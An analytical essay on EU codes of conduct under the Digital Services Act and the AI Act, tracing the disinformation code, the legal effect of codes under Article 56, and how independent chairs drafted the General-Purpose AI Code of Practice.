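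Griffin's main example is Twitter's withdrawal from the disinformation code. EU officials announced it in May 2023, some months after Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed most of its legal and policy staff. Věra Jourová, the Commission's Vice-President for Values and Transparency, acknowledged that the code was voluntary but said that Twitter had attracted a lot of attention by leaving, and that the Commission would scrutinise its compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". Griffin takes this as confirmation that the Commission is open to treating non-compliance with a voluntary code as a violation of Article 35.

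Jourová promised to look closely at whether a company obeys the law, which is not quite a claim that leaving a code breaks the law. An authority might reasonably pay more attention to a platform that has just dropped its commitments on disinformation.

Twitter's exit shows the political pressure on a company that leaves a code, but it happened too early to show how the Commission would use Recital 104 against one. The Commission designated the first very large platforms, including Twitter, on 25 April 2023, and their strictest duties began four months later. When Twitter left in May, it had no obligation under Article 35 that leaving could have violated. The disinformation code was also not yet a DSA code.

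The DSA's text supports a weaker version of Griffin's claim. A very large platform can refuse to sign if it gives proper reasons and reduces its risks in another way. The DSA does not define "proper", so a cautious legal department may well decide to sign rather than risk having its reasons rejected. The code remains optional for a company willing to argue with the Commission. Twitter left the code even though the DSA's duties were approaching.

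The pressure to sign also depends on how well the Commission enforces Article 35. If a platform doesn't expect the Commission to seriously investigate its systemic risks, it has little reason to collect evidence that it has reduced them.

### Griffin's case for codes, and her doubts

Griffin still wants the EU to make good use of codes. Articles 34 and 35 largely let platforms define their own risks and choose how to address them, so platforms may pick whatever is convenient. Someone has to make the duties more specific. The Commission could do this through guidelines, but Griffin is uneasy about giving an executive body too much control over the rules for online speech. Courts are more independent but slow. The GDPR had been in force for five years before a series of rulings clarified that Meta lacked a valid legal basis for its targeted advertising. Judges may also base their idea of good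 practice on what the industry already does.

A code can specify risks, measures and indicators in detail, with help from outside groups, and its parties can revise it faster than legislators can amend a regulation. It can also include companies that the relevant DSA duties do not cover. Advertisers and makers of "brand safety" software, for example, influence which posts can earn money, but the DSA's advertising transparency duties apply only to platforms.

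Griffin's strongest example is platform design. Most of the DSA's detailed rules on content deal with individual posts or users, such as the right to challenge a removal. These rules do little about harassment, which is hard to prevent by deleting one post at a time. Platforms have successfully tested alternatives, including prompts that ask users to reconsider an abusive comment and recommender systems that discourage divisive content. But Griffin doubts that platforms will use them reliably without regulatory pressure, and notes that X and Microsoft disbanded AI ethics teams that had led research in this area.

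The disinformation code already asks platforms to support research on safe design and to explain how they design their services to reduce the spread of disinformation. Griffin wrote in 2024 that its concrete results were not yet clear.

Griffin does not think regulators, companies and civil society realistically have the capacity to develop detailed codes on several subjects at once. The 2022 negotiation took a great deal of staff time, and the reporting and task-force meetings that followed require more. The Commission had also indicated that it would rely mainly on platforms' own risk assessments and on audits. This approach requires the least work from officials, but she thinks it gives the companies the most influence.

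She also worries about capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules meant for them. Large platforms have an advantage in the negotiations, and they also influence many of their potential critics by funding academic research and civil society groups. Their technical expertise could let them choose the indicators by which others judge them. The resulting code might only restate cheap measures they already use, such as automated moderation.

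The codes also raise a problem of legitimacy, because they can shape what happens to lawful speech even though neither the European Parliament nor the member states vote on them. Griffin sees a danger from the Commission as well as from companies. She describes the Commission as the least democratically representative of the EU's legislative institutions, and it can use invitations and the threat of enforcement to influence a code that officially belongs to its signatories. The timing made the problem worse. The parties negotiated the first codes before the DSA was settled, so outside groups could not know what legal weight the codes would later carry.

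These doubts are in some tension with Griffin's case for codes. Codes will improve platform design only if companies feel bound to follow them, but the more binding they are, the more it matters that no elected body approved them. Griffin proposes improving the drafting through open procedures, more participants from outside Brussels and the large western member states, and perhaps an independent expert with a mandate to stop very large platforms from dominating. The 2022 code had an honest broker, but the signatories still wrote the text. Better procedures would help with capture more than with capacity, since a wider and more open negotiation takes longer.

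### The planned code on age-appropriate design

The Commission had meanwhile begun work on a code for age-appropriate design, which means designing online services to suit the children who use them. The hate speech and disinformation codes both predated the DSA, so this was an early chance to write one with the law already in force. In *Crafting of the Code of Conduct on age-appropriate design kicks off today* (2023), the European Commission announced a special group to draft the code.

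The group first met on 13 July 2023. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting of the Special Group* (2023) list 20 organisations and individuals who attended, including children's charities, academics, the LEGO Group and several trade associations. None of the very large platforms was a member. The Commission said that inviting all 19 designated services would make the process unmanageable, so trade associations such as DOT Europe would represent their views.

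This differed considerably from the disinformation code. The Commission selected and chaired the group, and the largest platforms would eventually sign a text they had influenced only indirectly. According to the Commission, the group also had to set up a monitoring system with indicators and a baseline, and would continue until signatories adopted the code. It hoped to have a comprehensive text ready to sign on 11 February 2025.

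However, the process was only partly open. The Commission would publish minutes but keep the group's detailed work private, and members could not discuss the content of meetings with the press.

The February date passed without a finished code. By then, the Commission was preparing guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which requires online platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. Three members of the drafting group had signed Eurochild's *Note on the EC Art. 28 DSA guidelines* (2024) the previous October. The Commission published the guidelines on 14 July 2025. Their recommendations included making minors' accounts private by default, turning off features that encourage excessive use, and preventing other accounts from downloading or taking screenshots of what minors post (Kroet, 2025).

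The guidelines cover much of what the code was supposed to cover. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation treated them as a beginning in *EU guidelines map to 5Rights baseline* and urged the Commission to continue its work on the code. The delay is consistent with Griffin's warning about capacity, but a lack of staff or time may not have been the cause.

Guidelines were probably the easier route, since the Commission could issue them without persuading any company to sign. They also cover online platforms well below the 45 million user threshold and help national authorities apply Article 28. Unlike a code, though, guidelines involve no commitments from platforms. Auditors can check whether a very large platform complies with Article 28, but without a code they have no agreed child safety indicators that signatories have promised to report on.

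## The AI Act adopts the code as a stopgap for standards, 2023 to 2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Council and the European Parliament each added such rules to their own versions of the law, but neither version included codes of practice. Negotiators added the codes in the last weeks of talks, in November and December 2023, during a dispute about whether the law should bind model developers at all.

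### The "mandatory self-regulation" paper

By then, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that its Spanish presidency sent to national ambassadors on 28 November, describes the two starting positions. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose AI systems that companies might use for high-risk purposes, and would have let the Commission adjust those rules later. Parliament wanted the law itself to set duties for "foundation models", a common name for general-purpose models at the time. Developers would have had to meet these duties before anyone built the models into a product.

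France opposed binding duties on these models and won support from Germany and Italy. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reports that this opposition had put the whole law at risk by 10 November. The three governments then set out an alternative in a "non-paper", an unofficial discussion paper. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime.

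The phrase sounds contradictory. Euronews' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story, described the commitments as both voluntary and binding. The compulsory part was a model card, a document in which a developer describes what its model can do and where it fails. A card might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of bias studies, and the findings of testers who had tried to make the model misbehave. Its contents would be based on developers' own best practices.

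A public body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and didn't correct the problem, but only after a study of what had gone wrong and how best to address it.

The governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. For example, a language model does little harm until somebody uses it to reject job applicants, and the AI Act already had rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, thought Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). France and Germany also had domestic developers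 to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both pressed for lighter rules.

The worry about untested rules was reasonable because methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were immature in 2023. But a small company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model can't see how the developer trained it and may be unable to fix its faults. Rules that apply only to the tool would make this company responsible for problems that only the developer can solve. The proposal also required much more disclosure than action. Even if a model was dangerous, its developer could apparently have met the compulsory part by publishing a thorough model card.

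The scheme resembled the 2018 disinformation code, whose weaknesses regulators had described at length in 2020. An anonymous Parliament official told Euractiv that the proposal was "a declaration of war".

### How the codes survived

On 19 November, the Commission circulated a possible compromise that included stricter rules for the most powerful models, with codes of practice to help apply them. The Spanish presidency's note of 28 November turned this into draft articles. Under the draft, every provider of a general-purpose model would have binding duties, providers of models with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, would have more, and codes would explain how to meet these duties.

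The draft differed from the final Act in ways that later caused confusion. It required providers of models with systemic risk to engage with the Commission to help draw up codes. The Commission could approve a finished code by implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers granted in a law. Anyone who followed an approved code would have received "a presumption of conformity" with the duties it covered. The Council of the European Union was therefore considering giving codes the same legal effect as harmonised standards.

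Negotiators reached a deal on the whole law late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. They had settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed, and that the codes France, Germany and Italy had wanted would remain to help companies comply with the law. The Next Web (2023) reported that codes would put into practice "additional binding obligations" for very powerful models.

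The Act as adopted dropped the November draft's requirement that providers help draw up codes, and its presumption of conformity for those that followed an approved code. Trilogues are held in private, so it is hard to know who asked for these changes or why.

The three governments got part of what they wanted. Codes would fill the gap until standards existed, much as the paper had suggested, but binding duties and fines would back them. Belgium, which held the next Council presidency, explained the deal to national ambassadors in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dated 26 January. Belgium expected industry to develop the codes, with the member states taking part through the AI Board and the AI Office facilitating. The process would be open to companies, civil society and academia. The note also mentions that,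 as a concession, the Commission could not fine model providers during the first year the duties applied.

France still had doubts about the transparency requirements and trade secrets, and the outcome was uncertain until the end. But the ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, as Kroet reported for Euronews. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Article 56 step by step

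Article 56 resembles Article 45 of the DSA and shares some of its phrases. The AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" codes, much as the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services must under the DSA. *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the 2024 wording, also sets out what a code should contain, who may help write it, and what happens if the process fails.

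The AI Office and the AI Board must aim to ensure that codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The article singles out four subjects:

- how providers keep their technical documentation up to date;
- how detailed the public summary of training content should be;
- which systemic risks the most capable models create, and where those risks come from;
- how providers assess and manage those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

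This task is narrower than the one the DSA gives its codes. A DSA code can cover almost anything that helps apply that law, whereas an AI code's drafters start from a short list of statutory duties and can check their text against it.

Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and companies that build on the models "may support the process". This wording gives providers the more prominent role, but the article does not specify who writes the code or who decides its final content. It would have allowed providers to negotiate a code among themselves, as the platforms had done with the disinformation code. It gives no special role to the independent chairs who later wrote the GPAI Code.

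The provisions on measurement also leave a lot of discretion. Officials need only "aim to ensure" that a code sets out clear objectives and contains commitments or measures to achieve them, with key performance indicators "as appropriate", and that participants report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and what resulted. As under the DSA, indicators and reporting should reflect differences in participants' size, but this too is only something officials must aim to ensure. Article 56 does not require an independent audit of code commitments, whereas Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for one every year.

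Once a code exists, the AI Office and the AI Board must assess whether it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their conclusions. This adequacy assessment concerns the text of the code, not whether any particular company follows it. A positive result would mean that a provider could use the code to address its legal duties. The two bodies must also keep monitoring whether participants achieve the code's objectives.

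Under the 2024 text, the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity within the Union", after submitting a draft to a committee of member-state representatives. The Act did not specify what general validity would change for a company that had not signed. It might only have confirmed that every authority in the EU should recognise the code, or it might have prevented providers from complying in any other way. The latter would have made a voluntary code compulsory in practice, and the phrase "general validity" is weak support for that interpretation. The question no longer matters much, because Parliament and the Council removed the power in 2026.

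The AI Office may also invite providers to adhere to a finished code. A provider whose models carry no systemic risk can limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53, so a small developer need not accept commitments on risks such as biological weapons. Whether a model is classed as carrying systemic risk depends mainly on how much computation its developer used to train it. The Spanish presidency had proposed a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations), but the final figure was ten times lower, at 10^25, so more developers would face the stricter duties and the most demanding part of any code.

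Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force and three months before the duties began to apply. The signatories of the 2022 disinformation code had taken just over a year to revise an existing code, while the AI Office had no earlier code to build on.

If nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the result inadequate, the Commission could, but did not have to, adopt "common rules" by implementing act. These would have applied to every provider. The possibility of binding rules that they had not written gave companies a reason to help produce an acceptable code.

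### Three routes to compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) determine what a provider gains from following a code. Article 53(4) covers the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) has much the same wording for models with systemic risk. Under both, a provider can follow a harmonised standard, rely on a code, or show compliance in some other way.

A harmonised standard offers the strongest protection. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, compliance with one "grants providers the presumption of conformity" to the extent that the standard covers a duty. For example, a provider that followed a cybersecurity standard would get the presumption for its duty to protect its most capable models against cyberattack, but not for its duty to report serious incidents.

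A code has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows a code's security measures can present them as evidence, and officials will already know what they are and why the drafters chose them. This could save both sides much argument. But the Commission does not have to presume that the evidence is sufficient, and can ask whether the measures protect the provider's particular model.

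A provider that uses neither the code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Even a provider with a better security programme than the code's would have to explain it from scratch and persuade officials that it meets the legal duty. Recital 117 confirms that providers can choose this route even when a code or standard is available, so declining to sign is lawful, and the main disadvantages are paperwork and uncertainty.

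Whichever of the three routes a provider takes, and whether or not it signs a code, it has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55, including any duty to report incidents or protect a model. The routes differ in how the provider proves that it has complied.

One of the text's two awkward features is the word "approved". The sentence that allows providers to rely on codes does not require approval, but the sentence about alternative means applies to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code". It wasn't clear whether a positive adequacy assessment counted as approval or whether the Commission also had to adopt an implementing act. In the November 2023 draft, both sentences referred to a code the Commission had approved, so the word looks like a leftover in the final text. On the strictest reading, a provider relying on an adequate but unapproved code would still have had to demonstrate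 alternative means, which would have left little reason to rely on the code.

The other concerns the phrase "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, it could mean that a standard covering only technical documentation ends providers' right to rely on a code for copyright as well. Recital 117 suggests a more sensible reading, in which providers can still rely on a code for subjects that no standard covers, because it links the presumption to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable for the relevant duties. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, and Article 53(4) does not settle the point.

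### Code commitments and fines

Codes can also affect the fine when a provider has broken the law. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine. According to the text published by the European Commission, the Commission must also take into account commitments the provider made in a code of practice.

The DSA has no equivalent, so on this point the AI Act is closer to EU data protection law.

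Article 101 leaves the Commission to decide how much a provider's commitments should affect a fine, and whether they should lower or raise it. If a provider with a turnover of EUR 10 billion failed to report a serious incident on time, the maximum fine would be EUR 300 million. If the provider had followed the code's reporting procedure but made an honest mistake about when the deadline began, its commitments would be a good reason for a lower fine. If it had signed up to the procedure and then ignored it, the same commitments would be evidence that it knew what to do.

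Commitments might also help a company avoid a fine altogether. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a provider that carefully followed a code could argue that it had not been negligent. Breaking a code commitment is not a listed ground for a fine. As under the DSA, the Commission would have to find a breach of the law itself or of a measure it had requested under the law.

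### Why so many summaries got the presumption wrong

Many summaries of the AI Act nevertheless describe codes as having the legal effect of harmonised standards. LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (November 2024), a legal news summary, correctly called codes non-binding but added that "following these codes affords a 'presumption of conformity'" until formal standards are in place.

Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reached the opposite conclusion when the final GPAI Code appeared in July 2025. It said providers could use the code to help demonstrate compliance, but that adherence "does not reward organizations with a legal presumption of conformity".

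The blog is right, because Article 53(4) uses different words for the two instruments in consecutive sentences. Providers may "rely on" codes "to demonstrate compliance", while compliance with harmonised standards "grants" them a presumption. If the legislators had wanted both to have the same effect, they could have used the same words, as the November draft did when it gave approved codes a presumption. Recital 117 makes the same distinction. Providers "should be able to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance", and the recital mentions the presumption only for a harmonised standard that has been published and that the AI Office has assessed as suitable.

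The mistake is easy to understand. Going by everyday English, a reader might assume that a company that may "rely on" a code is safe once it follows the code. The phrase "until a harmonised standard is published" also suggests that the code temporarily does everything the standard will do later. LexisNexis seems to have combined the two sentences, attaching the standard's presumption to the code's time limit. The November 2023 draft may also have contributed, because it gave approved codes a presumption, but there is no evidence that LexisNexis used that draft.

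The idea has persisted outside the legal press. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stated that regulators "will assume" a provider complies with the law if it follows the code, which amounts to a presumption of conformity.

According to the GPAI Code's objectives, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". This does not quite rule out a presumption of conformity, which is not conclusive either because an authority can still rebut it. The wording of Article 53(4) is stronger evidence that adherence creates no such presumption, and since July 2026 a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has also stated that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

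The error matters most to a company deciding how much evidence to keep. A provider might follow every testing procedure in a code, but its engineers might notice that the tests miss a new way of getting dangerous instructions out of the model. If the provider believed in the presumption, it might file the test results and wait for the Commission to object. Under the actual text, it would be wiser to investigate and record what it did, because the Commission could ask it to show that it had managed the risk.

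### The legal effects side by side

Neither law grants a presumption of compliance to companies that follow a code, but they differ in most other respects. The table compares the DSA with the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| | DSA code | AI Act code |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | The Commission may accept adherence as an appropriate way to reduce systemic risks | A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance |
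| Cost of refusal | The Commission may hold an unexplained refusal against a very large platform | The provider must demonstrate alternative adequate means, unless it follows a harmonised standard |
| Expiry | None in the law | Providers may rely on the code until a harmonised standard is published |
| Fallback | Non-binding guidelines, or enforcement of the broad duties alone | The Commission may adopt binding common rules |
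| Effect on fines | The article on fines does not mention codes | The Commission must take code commitments into account |

The AI Act is clearer than the DSA about what a company gains by following a code. A recital in the DSA provides that following a code "may" count as appropriate mitigation. The AI Act puts a provider's right to rely on a code in its articles, which makes it harder for the Commission to dismiss a signatory's evidence without engaging with it.

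The DSA also expects a very large platform that declines an invitation to join a code to explain itself properly, while the AI Act lets a provider refuse for any reason, including dislike of the code, as long as it shows what it does instead. The AI Act's approach seems better for a regulator, since a company's reasons for refusing reveal little about whether its services are safe.

The expiry clause could weaken providers' incentive to put much work into a code. A provider that expects a standard soon might prefer to wait for the presumption and work on influencing the standard instead. Providers could more easily wait with older models, because they had until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. But no standard for these duties existed in 2024, and a provider launching a new model in late 2025 would need a way to show compliance immediately.

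The biggest difference is probably what the Commission can do without a code. If the largest platforms had refused to agree on a disinformation code, the Commission could have published guidelines or tried to enforce Article 35 as it stood. AI companies that blocked a code risked binding rules from the Commission. That threat was limited because the Commission would have needed to get its draft through a committee that included France, Germany and Italy, the governments that had opposed binding rules. Article 56 also allows the Commission to impose rules only if the code is unfinished or the AI Office finds it inadequate. It is much less clear what the Commission could do about a code that passed this assessment but proved weak in practice.

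## Independent chairs draft the GPAI Code, 2024 to 2025

Article 56 of the AI Act did not specify who would write the code. The European AI Office settled this in its *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024), published on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The office invited companies, civil society groups and academics to comment on a series of drafts, and asked independent experts to volunteer to write them. Both roles were unpaid, and the office allowed nine months for the whole process.

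### The plenary and its working groups

The AI Office also ran a public consultation, which closed on 18 September and drew 427 submissions. On 30 September it opened a plenary of everyone it had admitted to the process. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting online, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

To join the drafting, model providers had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. Civil society groups needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a wider group that the code would affect. Academics needed relevant expertise but could live anywhere. Unlike in the disinformation code negotiations, the AI Office did not expect participants to make commitments of their own, so a civil liberties group could join simply to argue about the text.

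Members of the plenary could join as many of its four working groups as they liked. The first covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt with the most capable models. One covered how to assess systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, another how to reduce it by technical means, and the third how a company should organise its risk management. Members could speak at a group's meetings or send written comments within two weeks, but they could not vote.

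The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the number of responses to the first two drafts.

| Version | Published | Form | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages | 354 submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages | 336 submissions |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents | Open until 30 March |
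| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | None invited |

This was demanding work for volunteers. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the comment period for the much longer second draft ran over Christmas. The third draft came about three weeks late because the chairs wanted to take account of the feedback and make the text legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. The final version missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by more than two months.

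Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright work, has since reported that only a few people could speak at plenary sessions, so most of the thousand participants had to rely on written comments. His account is unusually well informed, but he is also assessing a text he helped write.

National governments had little influence, although three had pushed for codes in 2023. The AI Board set up its steering group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, when drafting was well under way. Article 56 doesn't mention the European Parliament, but the chairs and the AI Office met its members in every round.

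### Separate workshops for providers

Model providers could do everything other plenary members could, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first for 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The chairs led the discussion and could ask companies about their consultation responses. By March 2025, the AI Office was scheduling a fourth round.

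The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share "high-level" minutes with the whole plenary. A children's charity could therefore learn that providers had objected to a measure, but perhaps not which company objected or what evidence it gave.

The order of events also favoured providers. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* describes the draft as based on the public consultation and a workshop with providers. Other participants discussed it in their working groups the following week. Before then, they had contributed in writing but had not had the same chance to question the chairs and answer the chairs' doubts.

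### What the chairs could decide

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The selection criteria were expertise, the ability to run a large drafting process, and independence, which ruled out any financial interest that might affect their judgement. Most worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Montréal. Only the chairs responsible for copyright were lawyers.

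On paper, the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what participants submitted. The AI Office asked the plenary to look for common ground, which it considered essential for reaching consensus, but it did not require the chairs to reach consensus or hold a vote. By contrast, committees that write European standards must work towards consensus. According to Peukert, the GPAI Code's chairs were free to adopt rules that some or even most participants rejected, and sometimes did.

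The independent chairs drafted the code but could not give it legal effect. Providers had to be willing to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board had to find it adequate. A chair who ignored every objection from OpenAI or Google therefore risked producing a code that nobody followed. The original plan included a closing plenary at which providers could say whether they expected to use the code.

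Providers also had to consider the threat of binding common rules, which the AI Office's call overstated. One passage said the Commission "will" provide common rules if the code proves inadequate, but the AI Act says only that it "may".

The AI Office also had considerable influence over the content. It chose the chairs, wrote the consultation questions and gave legal advice. It kept the template for the public summary of training content for itself, although Article 56 lists the level of detail in that summary among the subjects for codes. This moved an important subject from a voluntary text to a compulsory one, because every provider must use the template, including those that refuse to sign the code.

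The chairs and the AI Office did not always agree on where the chairs' job ended. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office inserted a box about the chairs' list of systemic risks. The office pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it signs the code, and that parts of the list "might ultimately be better placed" in official guidelines. The list stayed in the code, but the box was a public reminder that the Commission could interpret the law itself.

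Peukert thinks the text published on 10 July already reflected the red lines of all the main parties, since otherwise the signatures and official endorsement could not have followed within about three weeks. That seems plausible, and if so, nobody can tell from the final text how much of it the chairs would have written had they been free to ignore the companies and the Commission.

### How this differed from the platforms' negotiation

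The signatories of the 2022 disinformation code wrote the text themselves and chose which commitments to accept. Independent chairs, rather than the providers, drafted the GPAI Code. A provider that disliked a safety measure had to persuade a chair to change it, and other participants could argue against the change. If the chair kept the measure, the provider could not strike it out before signing. It could refuse to sign, but would then have to show compliance with the law in another way.

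Providers therefore lost much of their control over individual measures, but they could still threaten not to sign the code. The threat was strongest from the largest companies, because a frontier safety code without any frontier developers would have embarrassed the Commission. A small developer's refusal would have drawn little attention.

The new method also gave outside groups better access to the text. In 2022, rights groups had complained that they saw only selected portions of the disinformation code. In the AI process, anyone could read three complete drafts, and the chairs explained some of their changes in boxes beside the text. Participants could at least see when their suggestions had been dropped and complain in the next round.

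Peukert knows of no other EU instrument below the level of legislation whose drafting the institutions outsourced to independent experts in this way.

### The list of systemic risks

Changes to particular provisions show the chairs' freedom and its limits most clearly. One of the most disputed provisions was the list of risks that every signatory with a highly capable model would have to assess.

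The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had six:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Signatories had to treat all six as systemic risks and could identify others. The chairs knew the list was unfinished, and asked participants what criteria should make a risk systemic and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

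Five weeks later, the second draft listed five main risks. The chairs had moved automated AI research under a new heading, loss of human oversight, and narrowed the risk of manipulation. The first draft had mentioned loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge, but the second focused on harmful campaigns that depend on a model's advanced capabilities. The chairs put sexual abuse material in a second list of "additional risks for consideration", along with privacy violations and major accidents. Signatories had to consider these risks but did not have to treat them as systemic.

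A two-level list makes some sense. A developer can test whether its model helps people make nerve agents, and few other kinds of software create that danger. It is harder to measure how one model affects privacy across Europe, and much of the effect depends on the companies that build products with it. But "consider" is a weak requirement, because a company could meet it with a short meeting and a memo.

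*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports that critics attacked the second draft for making serious concerns such as large-scale discrimination optional. The criticism generally fits the second list of risks, but the example is wrong because that draft kept large-scale illegal discrimination among the five main risks. The third draft weakened the second list further, to risks "for potential consideration", which led to more complaints.

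Measure 2.1 of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories always to assess the risks specified in an appendix, of which there are now four: weapons of the kinds named in the first draft, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks that their model could create, analyse them and decide which are systemic. According to ALLAI, they have to start from broad types of risk, including risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

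Torchio and Goodger welcome this but overstate the change when they conclude that the final code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. A company must assess cyber offence whatever it thinks of the danger, but it must give discrimination the same assessment only if its own analysis finds the risk systemic. Still, the company now has to carry out and document that analysis, which is considerably more than considering the risk. Torchio and Goodger themselves want a future revision to add discrimination to the appendix.

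### The disappearance of performance indicators

The chairs originally planned three levels of detail, with key performance indicators at the lowest level. The first draft had hardly any of these indicators, which the chairs blamed on a lack of time. They promised to add more detail later.

The second draft contained sample metrics. One was the percentage of 16 commitments for which a company's safety framework included written procedures, with a target of 100%. Another was the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable level.

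These figures would have been easy to check, but they measured how complete a company's paperwork was, so a company could have scored 100% with 16 useless procedures. Much better numbers are hard to devise for some of these risks, because nobody can count the biological attacks that a safeguard prevented. The chairs described the samples as preliminary and asked for comments.

In the third draft, the chairs dropped the indicators, told participants not to expect any in the final code, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The Act allowed this, since Article 56 asks for performance indicators only "as appropriate". As a result, the GPAI Code has no measure comparable to the ratio of fact-check views that platforms report for each member state under the disinformation code. To compare two AI companies, the AI Office has to read what each has written about its own methods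 and judge whether those methods are good enough.

### The three final chapters

The final code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had proposed separate codes for similar subjects in March 2025, partly to clarify the discussions. The working groups had been diverging anyway. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to keep the drafts consistent but never did, and the third draft already had a separate document for each subject.

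The transparency chapter is the simplest. It includes a Model Documentation Form in which a provider records the information that the AI Office and companies building on the model may need. A small developer can fill in one form instead of working out from the statute what its documentation should contain. The Act exempts most providers of open models from the duties this chapter covers, so they don't need it.

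The copyright chapter applies to every signatory, including those with open models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, when crawling the web, signatories must collect only lawfully accessible material and respect machine-readable signals such as robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated programs should avoid. They must also avoid websites known for copyright infringement, reduce the chance that their models reproduce protected works, and give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

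Following the chapter helps a provider show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but does not protect the provider if a court finds that it infringed copyright. The chapter is also weaker than the first draft in at least one way, because it does not include that draft's commitment to carry out reasonable checks on data sets before buying them. Torchio and Goodger complain that the final measures deal essentially with web crawling, although developers also obtain data in other ways, such as from users of their own platforms.

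The safety and security chapter is the longest of the three and applies only to models with systemic risk. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reports that the drafters meant it to cover between 5 and 15 providers at a time, while about 33 models exceeded the Act's computing threshold when the code came out. One company can have several such models, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Prović thinks the rules could apply to many more developers than the drafters intended. Prović works at the AI Office, which supervises these companies, though the brief gives her own views.

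### A safety framework, step by step

Commitment 1 of the safety chapter concerns a Safety and Security Framework, a document in which a provider describes how it keeps the systemic risks of its models acceptable. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" these risks but does not specify how. The commitment sets out a series of steps, with dates, for doing so.

Suppose a company is training a model that is exceptionally good at programming. It has to define tiers for each systemic risk it assesses. For cyber offence, it might set one tier for a model that helps beginners carry out known attacks and a higher one for a model that can find and exploit new flaws without expert help. It must describe the protections it would need at each tier. It must also estimate, as a date range or probability distribution if it prefers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest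 tier any of its models has reached.

The framework must also name who in the company is responsible for each part of the process. If governments or other outside bodies influence whether the company goes ahead with a model, the framework must explain how.

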